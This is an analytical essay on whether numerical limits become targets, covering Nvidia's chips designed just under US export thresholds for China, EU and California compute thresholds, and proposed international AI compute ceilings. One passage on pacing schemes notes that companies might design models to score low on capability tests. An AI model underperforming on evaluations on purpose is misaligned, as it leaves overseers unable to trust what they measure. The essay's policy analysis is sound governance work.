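Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to sell China any AI chip above certain numerical limits. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips for training AI models, responded to each version of the limits by designing a chip that fell below them. Its designs are the closest evidence on whether AI companies treat a numerical limit as a design goal. The European Union and California have also set thresholds for training compute, but developers that cross them only take on extra legal duties.

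### The export limits of 2022 and 2023

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau required a license for any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored 4,800 or more for processing performance. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. The bureau expected to refuse most applications for China.

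The data transfer rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But a chip needed a license only if it reached both thresholds, so a designer could avoid the rule by keeping the chip below either one.

On October 17, 2023, the bureau dropped the transfer rate from the test. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, it believed that the chips Nvidia had designed around the first rule could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability." The new rule relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is almost the same score as before, and on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. For data center chips going to China, the two numbers worked as follows:

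| Requirement | TPP and density |
|---|---|
| Full license, usually refused | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92 |
| Expedited license, with an application 25 days before shipment | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 |
| None | Anything lower |

The density limit was aimed at buyers who might combine many small chips to equal a few restricted ones. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials also said it would cover the A800 and H800, the two chips Nvidia was then selling in China.

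### The chips Nvidia made for China

The table compares three of Nvidia's chips for China with the limit each had to stay under and with the standard version Nvidia sold elsewhere.

| Chip | Limit | Chip's figure | Standard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | Below 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s (A100) |
| H800 (2023) | Below 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s (H100) |
| H20 (after the 2023 rule) | Below 2,400 TPP | 2,368 TPP | About 15,800 TPP (H100) |

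Chinese server makers were advertising Nvidia's A800 chip within about a month of the first rule, as Lee reported in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (2022). Nvidia had said the limits put about $400 million of sales at risk in a single quarter. It told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it." That assurance mattered because the rule also covered chips whose transfer rate a user could raise by reprogramming them.

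*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) reports that the A800 and H800 were otherwise nearly the same as the A100 and H100. The H800 also lost some speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters little for AI. Its TPP was therefore about 15,800, more than three times the limit, and it stayed legal only because of its transfer rate. Nvidia set the transfer rate a third below the limit but kept almost all of the processing performance.

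The H20 came much closer to its limit. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. Multiplying by eight gives a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 at which the next set of restrictions began. To keep its density below 3.2 as well, a chip with that TPP needs more than 740 square millimeters of circuitry. A company can meet both limits by disabling much of a large, powerful chip, which lowers its performance without reducing its area.

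Nvidia kept the H20 strong in areas the new rule didn't limit. The chip had only about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, but its memory was at least as fast, and its transfer rate was back at 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's.

Fast memory is especially useful for inference, or running a model after training, because a language model writes its answer one small piece at a time and the chip has to read a large amount of data from memory for each piece. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates that the H20 can perform 74 operations for every byte it reads before its processors become the bottleneck, compared with about 590 for the H100. Writing answers normally takes fewer than 74 operations per byte, so the H20 loses little there. Reading a long prompt takes far more, and the H20 is slow at it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted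 the sales stopped, said the H20 was about 20 percent faster than the H100 for inference but much worse for training.

Some of this was luck. The bureau had aimed its 2023 rule at chips for training the most advanced models, and the H20 was far weaker at that. Inference then became more important, partly because developers began using it to generate training data and to let models reason at length before answering. The Institute proposed adding a limit on memory speed, which would have changed what the rule measured for a second time.

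### What the chips show about planning targets

Nvidia made weaker versions of its existing A100 and H100 chips for China because these limits barred it from selling the originals there. The limits would have worked as planning targets only if a company had made a chip more powerful than it otherwise wanted in order to reach the permitted maximum, and Nvidia did not do this with any of its chips for China.

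The evidence is still clearer than for the Soviet missiles that stopped just under the limit of 820, because Nvidia was selling the unrestricted chips in other countries at the same time. The restrictions also greatly limited what China could buy. Del Sozzo et al. calculated that by 2025 Nvidia's best chip had 3.54 times the processing performance of the best one it could have exported under the 2022 limits, and 23.6 times that of the best one it could have exported under the later limits.

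Chinese developers reduced the limit's effect on their models by redesigning their software. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how the company's engineers worked around the H800's slower data transfer between chips. They put eight fast network cards in each server and avoided a training method that splits each step across several chips, because it requires those chips to exchange data constantly. They also arranged the work so that chips could exchange data while calculating.

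### From the H20 to the H200

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) estimates that Nvidia produced about a million H20s in 2024 and 460,000 in 2025. By April 2025 three Chinese companies had ordered roughly 1.3 million more, worth $16 billion. The American government then told Nvidia that exporting the H20 violated a separate rule on supercomputers, so the chip's TPP of 2,368 was no longer enough to permit exports. The administration later agreed to license some H20 sales, but Chinese regulators banned imports of the chip.

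In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an improved H100 with faster memory. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) gives the H200's TPP as 15,800, which is more than six times the H20's and more than three times the level that normally requires a full license. Trump had refused to allow the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the bureau began reviewing H200 applications case by case, and Washington eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

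Once Nvidia could get a license for a standard chip, it no longer had to design a weaker one to fit under a limit. This is further evidence that the limits had held it back. But Beijing wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, and it restricted imports of the H200. In November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had stopped but did not explain why. Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

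China's purchases stayed well below what Washington was willing to allow because the Chinese government put another goal ahead of its companies' need for more computing power. The case differs from an arms ceiling because the permission came from a rival, which could withdraw it. That same week, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in data centers abroad, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported.

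### The limit on supercomputers

The supercomputer rule limits what buyers do with chips. It bars companies from supplying chips for any Chinese computing system that can perform 200 quadrillion single-precision (32-bit) operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s would reach that limit. If buyers had treated it as a target, they would have built many clusters of slightly fewer than 2,700 H20s.

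The Institute for Progress thought this unlikely. The April 2025 orders would have filled almost 500 such clusters, and developers prefer large clusters because they are more efficient for training. Its best evidence of a breach was that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had apparently trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. With fewer than 2,700 chips, the training would have taken four to nine months. DeepSeek trained a model of similar size on H800s in less than two months.

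This evidence is circumstantial. Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took, and its published instructions mentioned H20s only for fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training. Still, the contrast with Nvidia makes sense, because a company has much less reason to design around a limit that it can exceed unnoticed. Anyone can compare a chip's published specifications with an export limit, but officials in Washington cannot easily count the chips in a Chinese data center.

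### Thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares such laws and finds that all of them base duties on training compute and none on inference compute.

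If developers wanted to avoid these duties, an unusually large number of models should fall just below the thresholds. No published study seems to test for this. The closest evidence is a check in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts how many models will exceed various thresholds. Its statistical model implied that 23 models would be above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted 24. If many developers had been stopping just short of the threshold, the count should have been lower than the forecast.

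That is only weak evidence against clustering. The forecast drew partly on Epoch AI's own data, so the two numbers are not independent, and the EU's duties for these models began only in August 2025. The forecast implies about 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. A count far below that could mean that developers were avoiding the threshold or that growth had slowed.

Even a good study of these thresholds would be weaker evidence about how companies respond to a ban than Nvidia's chips are. Nvidia loses a sale if its chip is over the limit and it can't get a license, whereas a developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP can still release its model but faces some paperwork and scrutiny. If a larger model is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, few developers would make it smaller to avoid that. A lack of clustering below the threshold would therefore be weak evidence of how they would respond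 to a ban. But if developers did cluster below a threshold that only triggers reporting, they would probably take a ban even more seriously.

A proper test would resemble the methods economists use to find taxpayers who keep their income just below a tax threshold. Researchers would group models by training compute and fit a smooth curve to the counts well above and well below 10^25 FLOP. They would then compare the curve with the actual number of models close to the threshold, before and after the EU law took effect. Repeating the comparison at levels with no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would show how often clusters appear by chance.

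The test could also show whether developers were cutting models back to avoid duties or treating the threshold as a target to build up to. If they were cutting back, the number of extra models just below the threshold should roughly match the number missing just above it. If the threshold had drawn smaller developers upward, the extra models would outnumber those missing above, and there would be a gap further down the scale.

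Chip shortages could make it look as if a company kept a model under the EU threshold to avoid regulation. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for Hunyuan-Large, about a third of that threshold. American export controls more likely explain that figure than a wish to avoid European paperwork. Researchers would therefore need to compare companies that sell in Europe with companies that don't, and account for the chips each could buy.

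Developers could also stay below a threshold without giving up much capability. *Beyond Training* cites four ways to do this that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model that is already trained, and using more compute at inference. The last resembles what Nvidia did with the H20, because both improve something the rule doesn't limit. This list is not evidence that any developer has used these methods to avoid a law.

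The biggest obstacle is that most well-known commercial developers do not publish their training compute, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out, so outsiders have to estimate it. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, and a real cluster below the threshold would be hard to distinguish from the models around it. The European Commission's AI Office could do better because the law lets it ask developers for the actual figures.

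## Whether a generous AI compute ceiling would become a planning target

In 2025 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed an international limit on the computation that could go into any AI model's output. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, set the limit at 10^27 FLOP. That was more than any developer had yet used, so no company would have had to cut back at first. But if developers who would otherwise have stopped at a tenth of the limit had used all of it, the limit would have led them to build larger models.

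No government seems to have endorsed Aguirre's figure or any other as an international ceiling. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow down, saying that the United States had to stay ahead of China. The executive who made the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit on both countries might not be achievable. Nobody can yet observe how developers respond to such a ceiling, so any answer about whether it would become a planning target depends on what they would build without one.

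### Ceilings above and below the frontier

Aguirre wanted a limit that inspectors could verify and that would prevent a runaway advance to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He also proposed that no AI system run faster than 10^20 FLOP a second, roughly the speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips by his conversion. Developers would have to report any model that used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of his 10^27 FLOP cap. He admitted that a compute limit is a blunt tool and that "unless it is quite low" it probably would not prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society.

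The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* set out the steps. The American government would first ask companies that use American chips not to start any training run above the cap. Within about a year, it would make them register large runs and require chipmakers to let a regulator grant or withhold permission remotely. The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if this seemed safe.

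The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, drafted an agreement that would set a limit below what leading developers already use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Monitoring would begin at 10^22 FLOP, a level that hobbyists would not reach by accident. People could keep using existing models, since copies of many are public, but nobody could use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

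*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an international agreement. Their thresholds range from MIRI's 10^24 FLOP to Aguirre's 10^27, a thousand times as much.

A third approach lets the ceiling rise. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, recommended it in *AI 2040*, published in 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Countries may increase their production of AI chips fourfold each year, and by 2032 the American cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents, according to limits quoted in a review titled *Plan A by AI 2040*. The cap still holds companies back in the scenario, because they want so many chips that permits become expensive.

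The closest thing to an official ceiling was an American export rule of January 2025. It put most countries in a middle tier and let each import chips equal to about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains. Switzerland and Saudi Arabia had the same cap. Countries that adopted American chip controls could have their caps raised by up to 100 percent, and weaker chips such as the H20 did not count toward the cap. The US government rescinded the rule before the period ended, so it gives no evidence on whether countries would have bought up to their caps.

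| Limit | What it counts | Figure | Compared with existing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Computation behind one model's output | 10^27 FLOP | Above any model trained by 2025 |
| MIRI draft | Computation for training one model | 10^24 FLOP | Slightly below models near the 2025 state of the art |
| *AI 2040* scenario | American AI chips in 2032 | 5 billion H100-equivalents | About 250 times the number of frontier chips worldwide in 2026 |
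| US export rule | Chips a country could import, 2025–27 | About 50,000 H100s | Varied by country |

### The case for starting high

A government that accepts a ceiling above its current level doesn't have to scrap anything. In 1974 Brezhnev refused to go below 2,400 launchers because a lower limit would have forced him to dismantle missiles. Governments with leading AI companies would have a similar objection to a limit of 10^24 FLOP. With a cap on each model, negotiators also don't have to divide a total between countries. The reviewer of *AI 2040* expected the plan's national limits on robots to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, and saw no obvious formula for balancing the interests of the United States and China.

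A high ceiling would also be easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. MIRI's draft estimates that 16 H100s would take around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a day, 10^27 in three years and 10^28 in 31 years. A country that hid a data center just too small for satellites to find could therefore break MIRI's limit almost at once, but would need many such sites, or much faster chips, to break a limit of 10^28.

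An early agreement would also leave fewer chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. New chips are much easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for those sold before the agreement. In five years, tightening a generous ceiling already in force might therefore be easier than introducing a strict one.

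Governments that had built a system to enforce one compute threshold could use it to enforce a lower one, although they would have more sites to watch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes such a system, a "Compute Pause Button" that would use chip controls and licenses to block any training run above a critical level.

Whether the parties would later lower a compute ceiling is a separate question. Kissinger argued that a cap had to come before reductions. SALT II did set a lower ceiling than Vladivostok, but the Soviet Union never made the required reductions. The Vladivostok ceiling helped negotiators agree on a lower number, but that was easier than getting a government to comply with it.

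### How a ceiling could pull developers up

The argument that a ceiling would become a target applies mostly to countries that are behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. An equal ceiling would give China the same rights as the United States, but it would also make any Chinese shortfall easy to measure. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million frontier AI chips to China. If each were as fast as an H100, a training run of 10^28 FLOP would occupy all of them for about 14 weeks. Chinese officials who wanted more money for chips could point to that figure, much as Ford told reporters that the United States had an obligation to stay up to 2,400 launchers.

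American officials could do the same. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a program "like" the Manhattan Project its top recommendation, to reach artificial general intelligence first. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated that such a project could bring the growth of training compute forward by two years. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* put that growth at about fourfold a year, so two years would mean a sixteenfold increase. Officials planning such a program would have to decide how large a model to pay for, and they could take that number from a treaty limit, as Congress took one from the naval treaties in 1934.

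A ceiling might also make investors more willing to pay for very large models. An investor in a 10^28 FLOP model today has to worry that a rival will soon train one ten times as large. A ceiling would make that illegal, so the investment would be safer. Investors might also treat the maximum as the size a serious company needs to reach, just as credit card lenders charged the highest rate that state law allowed. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

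Evidence from other limits only partly supports these arguments. Russia left most of its room for extra launchers unused under New START. China restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 even though Washington had agreed to license the chip. The governments that did build towards a limit already wanted more and had the money. A ceiling is therefore unlikely to make a country start an AI program it had no interest in, but it could help supporters of an existing program ask for a larger one.

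Few people seem to have compared AI ceilings with SALT. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* makes only a general comparison, calling the AI Futures Project's plan an arms control deal "at the most basic level." The review of *AI 2040* uses the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, as its precedent. Aguirre's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Neither precedent involved two rivals agreeing on a limit above what one of them already had.

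### Two developers under a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP

Suppose two developers, A and B, each plan to train one large model, and governments set a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP per model. Without the ceiling, A would use 3 × 10^27 FLOP and B would use 8 × 10^27. If both instead use everything the ceiling allows, A uses more than three times the compute it planned and B uses a quarter more. Their combined training compute rises from 1.1 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

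If both developers would otherwise have reached 3 × 10^28, the same ceiling cuts their total compute by two-thirds, even though both train up to it. An inspector would see identical models in the two cases. The table also includes a mixed case, in which B would have gone far past the ceiling and A would have stayed below it.

| Plans without a ceiling | Total without a ceiling | Total if both train at the ceiling | Change |
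|---|---|---|---|
| A at 3 × 10^27, B at 8 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 | +82% |
| A at 3 × 10^27, B at 3 × 10^28 | 3.3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 | −39% |
| Both at 3 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 | −67% |

In the mixed case, the ceiling leads A to use more compute than it planned but still lowers the total. If A planned to use 3 × 10^27, the total falls whenever B would have used more than 1.7 × 10^28 without the ceiling.

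Negotiators would not know which case they were in. Suppose they thought that only the first and last were possible, and that both developers would certainly build to the ceiling. The ceiling would add 0.9 × 10^28 FLOP in the first case and remove 4 × 10^28 in the last, so on average it would reduce training compute if the last case had a probability above about 18 percent. A generous ceiling can therefore be worth having even if developers treat it as a target, provided there is a fair chance that they would otherwise have gone well beyond it.

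The total may be the wrong thing to measure. If the main danger comes from the most powerful model, a ceiling makes the first case only slightly worse, because the largest model grows by 25 percent. If the danger comes from the number of developers with very powerful models, a ceiling makes the mixed case worse in one respect, because two developers reach 10^28 instead of one. MIRI and Aguirre worry mainly about superintelligence, so they would presumably give the most weight to the largest model.

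The example also treats plans as fixed, which is more realistic for launchers than for AI. At fourfold growth a year, A would go from 3 × 10^27 to 10^28 in about ten months without any encouragement, and B would get there in about two. Within 20 months both would have passed 3 × 10^28, so the situation in the table's first row would soon become the one in its last. A ceiling could encourage developers to use more compute for a year or so and then limit them for as long as it lasted. At that rate, a ceiling set at ten times the compute of the largest existing model would lose all its headroom in about 20 months, so Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27, proposed in 2025, may have little left.

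### Where launchers and computing power differ

American officials in 1974 planned to stop well short of 2,400 launchers, but leading AI companies have no comparable stopping point. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, reports that these companies were mainly short of electricity for data centers in 2024 and 2025, and that chips became the tightest constraint in 2026. It quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "Right now, again, it's chips." A company that already buys every chip it can get would want more even without a treaty.

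Goldstein and Salib note that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slowing down in September 2026. If they meant it, each company may be expanding partly because the others are. A ceiling would probably restrain these companies, and some might welcome it.

The developers that a generous ceiling could prompt to build more are further behind. Epoch AI has forecast that between about 10 and 80 notable models will have used more than 10^26 FLOP by 2027, depending on how fast the field grows. A developer at 10^26 would need a hundred times as much compute to reach a ceiling of 10^28. Few could pay for that without help from a government or a very large investor, and they would have to compete with the leading companies for scarce chips. The developers most likely to build up to the ceiling are those within about a factor of ten of it whose governments want parity and can afford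 it.

Catching up is part of the purpose of the AI Futures Project's plan, which lets dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier so that no single project gains an overwhelming lead. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists letting companies in several countries reach comparable levels of capability as one of the plan's principles. Critics of Vladivostok would have called that licensing a buildup. The AI Futures Project accepts it because it thinks a small group with the only superintelligent AI could end up in control of the world.

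Aguirre's cap also differs from the Vladivostok accord in what it counts. The accord limited each country's total number of launchers, whereas the cap limits each model. It is more like SALT II's limit on warheads per missile, but it does not limit the number of models. A company could train ten different models at 10^27 FLOP each. It could also train several versions and discard most of them, since Aguirre's rules would not count a trial that people had looked at and rejected. Whether one model reached the cap would therefore be a poor measure of how much computing power a company used.

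The cap in *AI 2040* applies to a country's total, as the launcher ceilings did, but companies can trade the permits under it. A company that doesn't need its permit can sell it to one that does, so permits are unlikely to go unused while they are valuable. In 1979 the United States was 117 launchers below its ceiling and could not sell the unused allowance. If it could have, the two countries' combined total would probably have come closer to their combined ceiling. Trading lowers the cost of complying with a limit, but it removes the unused room that a generous ceiling might otherwise leave.

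Computing power is also easier to redirect than missiles are. A data center that serves customers can be switched to training, so a country that builds up under a generous limit on chips could break a limit on training much faster. Tom Davidson calls this stock of chips "dry tinder." He argues that if the AI Futures Project's deal collapsed, the resulting race would be "much faster and more dangerous" than if there had been no deal. The plan calls for destroying chips made after the agreement if the deal breaks down. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that even a delay of days could be fatal, and that a country preparing to cheat might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanisms.

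The reviewer of *AI 2040* was less worried, and thought the danger would depend more on how well people understood how to control AI when the race began. The agreement would have given researchers extra years to study this. Both points could be right. If so, a ceiling on chips that rises fourfold a year gives researchers more time but makes the outcome worse if it fails. Launchers posed less of this problem because a country leaving SALT would have needed years to build many more of them.

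### Better algorithms as growth outside the count

A compute ceiling limits arithmetic operations but not improvements that let a developer do more with each one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warns that such improvements gradually weaken the link between any fixed threshold and the risk it is supposed to represent. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell 2.5-fold a year. If the most capable AI systems improved at that rate, he writes, a limit on computation "would not be a useful one for very long." Over five years the improvement would be almost 100-fold, so a developer held at 10^28 FLOP could train a model that would have taken about 10^30 FLOP at the start.

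An earlier CNAS report estimated that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. The estimate includes cheaper chips as well as better algorithms, so it overstates the growth that a FLOP ceiling would miss. But it shows how quickly developers who are behind can match an old frontier while staying well below the ceiling.

Developers can also use more computation outside the main training run. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers began using more computation for answering questions and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A ceiling on the main training run alone would not have covered either change in how developers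 used computation. Aguirre's ceiling would have counted the reinforcement learning as training and limited how fast the finished model could run.

None of this growth is displacement in the sense SALT's critics meant, because no ceiling was in force. The MIRVs on the Poseidon missile likewise predated any SALT limit. Developers would look for efficient algorithms even without a ceiling, though a ceiling would give them another reason to, just as limits on chips encouraged DeepSeek to redesign its software.

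Researchers disagree about whether a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If so, a ceiling would also limit much of the growth it doesn't count. Another commenter feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The plan aims to slow algorithmic progress directly while letting the number of chips grow. Another participant preferred nearly the opposite, with very tight limits on chips and no attempt to stop better algorithms. This participant thought the chip limits alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

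A generous cap on each model would do less than either of these, because researchers can test new ideas on small models. Its effect on algorithms would depend on whether those ideas must be tested near the ceiling to show that they work.

### Drafting a ceiling that is harder to treat as a target

Negotiators could make the ceiling fall on a schedule. To offset a 2.5-fold yearly improvement in algorithms, a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP would have to drop to 4 × 10^27 after one year, 1.6 × 10^27 after two and about 10^26 after five. A developer well below the ceiling would then have little reason to build up to it, because the computing power it bought to do so would soon exceed what it could legally use on one model.

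The danger is that before each cut in the ceiling, AI companies could rush to train models that would be illegal a year later, as American officials sped up large nuclear tests before the threshold test ban. The agreement would have to cover the use of those models as well as their training. MIRI's separate limit on further training of old models would deal with part of this problem.

The agreement could also count several quantities. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes making companies spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving customers and at least 25 percent on published safety research, leaving no more than 5 percent for everything else. The government would measure the capabilities of new models and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast. These measurements would detect progress from better algorithms, which a count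 of operations alone misses, but companies might design models to score low on the tests.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest limiting research on new capabilities to 15 percent of a company's computing power, with independent auditors checking the figures. Their example company starts at 64 percent. A percentage has an advantage over a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP because it gives outsiders no fixed number to build up to. But a company could enlarge its allowance by buying more chips. If its total computing power grew fourfold in a year, 15 percent of the new total would equal 60 percent of the old one, close to the original 64 percent. Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration driven by AI doing AI research, by about a year. They want governments to use that year to prepare a more durable agreement.

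Capping both the size of each model and total computing power would close some of these gaps, since a company could not train ten maximum-size models or expand without limit to enlarge its research share. Each additional limit would also give negotiators another number to argue about. SALT II's nested sublimits restricted warheads better than the launcher ceiling alone, but the Soviet Union still came within two launchers of one of those sublimits.

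An AI agreement could state that nobody has a right or a duty to reach the maximum. Soviet leaders treated the Vladivostok number as an entitlement when Carter proposed a lower one in 1977. The agreement could instead prohibit training above a figure, state that the figure is not a measure of equality between the parties, and allow later cuts without compensation. Tradable permits would undermine this approach, because companies that had paid for them would fight any attempt to reduce their value.

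Such wording would help most in later negotiations. It would do less to restrain domestic budgets, because leaders can claim an obligation that the agreement doesn't contain, as Ford did with the Vladivostok accord. Governments could promise to keep the ceiling out of their spending laws, but a treaty can't stop ministers from citing it in speeches.

Fixed review dates would let governments respond to changes in algorithms. The Vladivostok accord allowed about six years before new talks, which would be far too slow for AI. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, the same ceiling allows the equivalent of 2.5 times as much computation a year later, so it is reasonable to review the ceiling at least once a year. Aguirre's plan lets the international agency change the cap after discussions with the member countries, but it sets no date and leaves the old figure in place until they agree.

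The default if governments fail to agree at a review may matter more than the review's date. If the ceiling stayed where it was, any country that wanted to keep its headroom could refuse to negotiate. If the ceiling fell automatically, that country would have to persuade the others to keep it up, though it might leave the agreement instead. Reviews would also give governments a reason to keep computing power they would otherwise retire, as the United States kept about 250 old launchers for the SALT talks. To discourage this, the agreement could fix the size of each automatic cut in advance, so that no country could get a smaller cut by arriving at the review with more chips.
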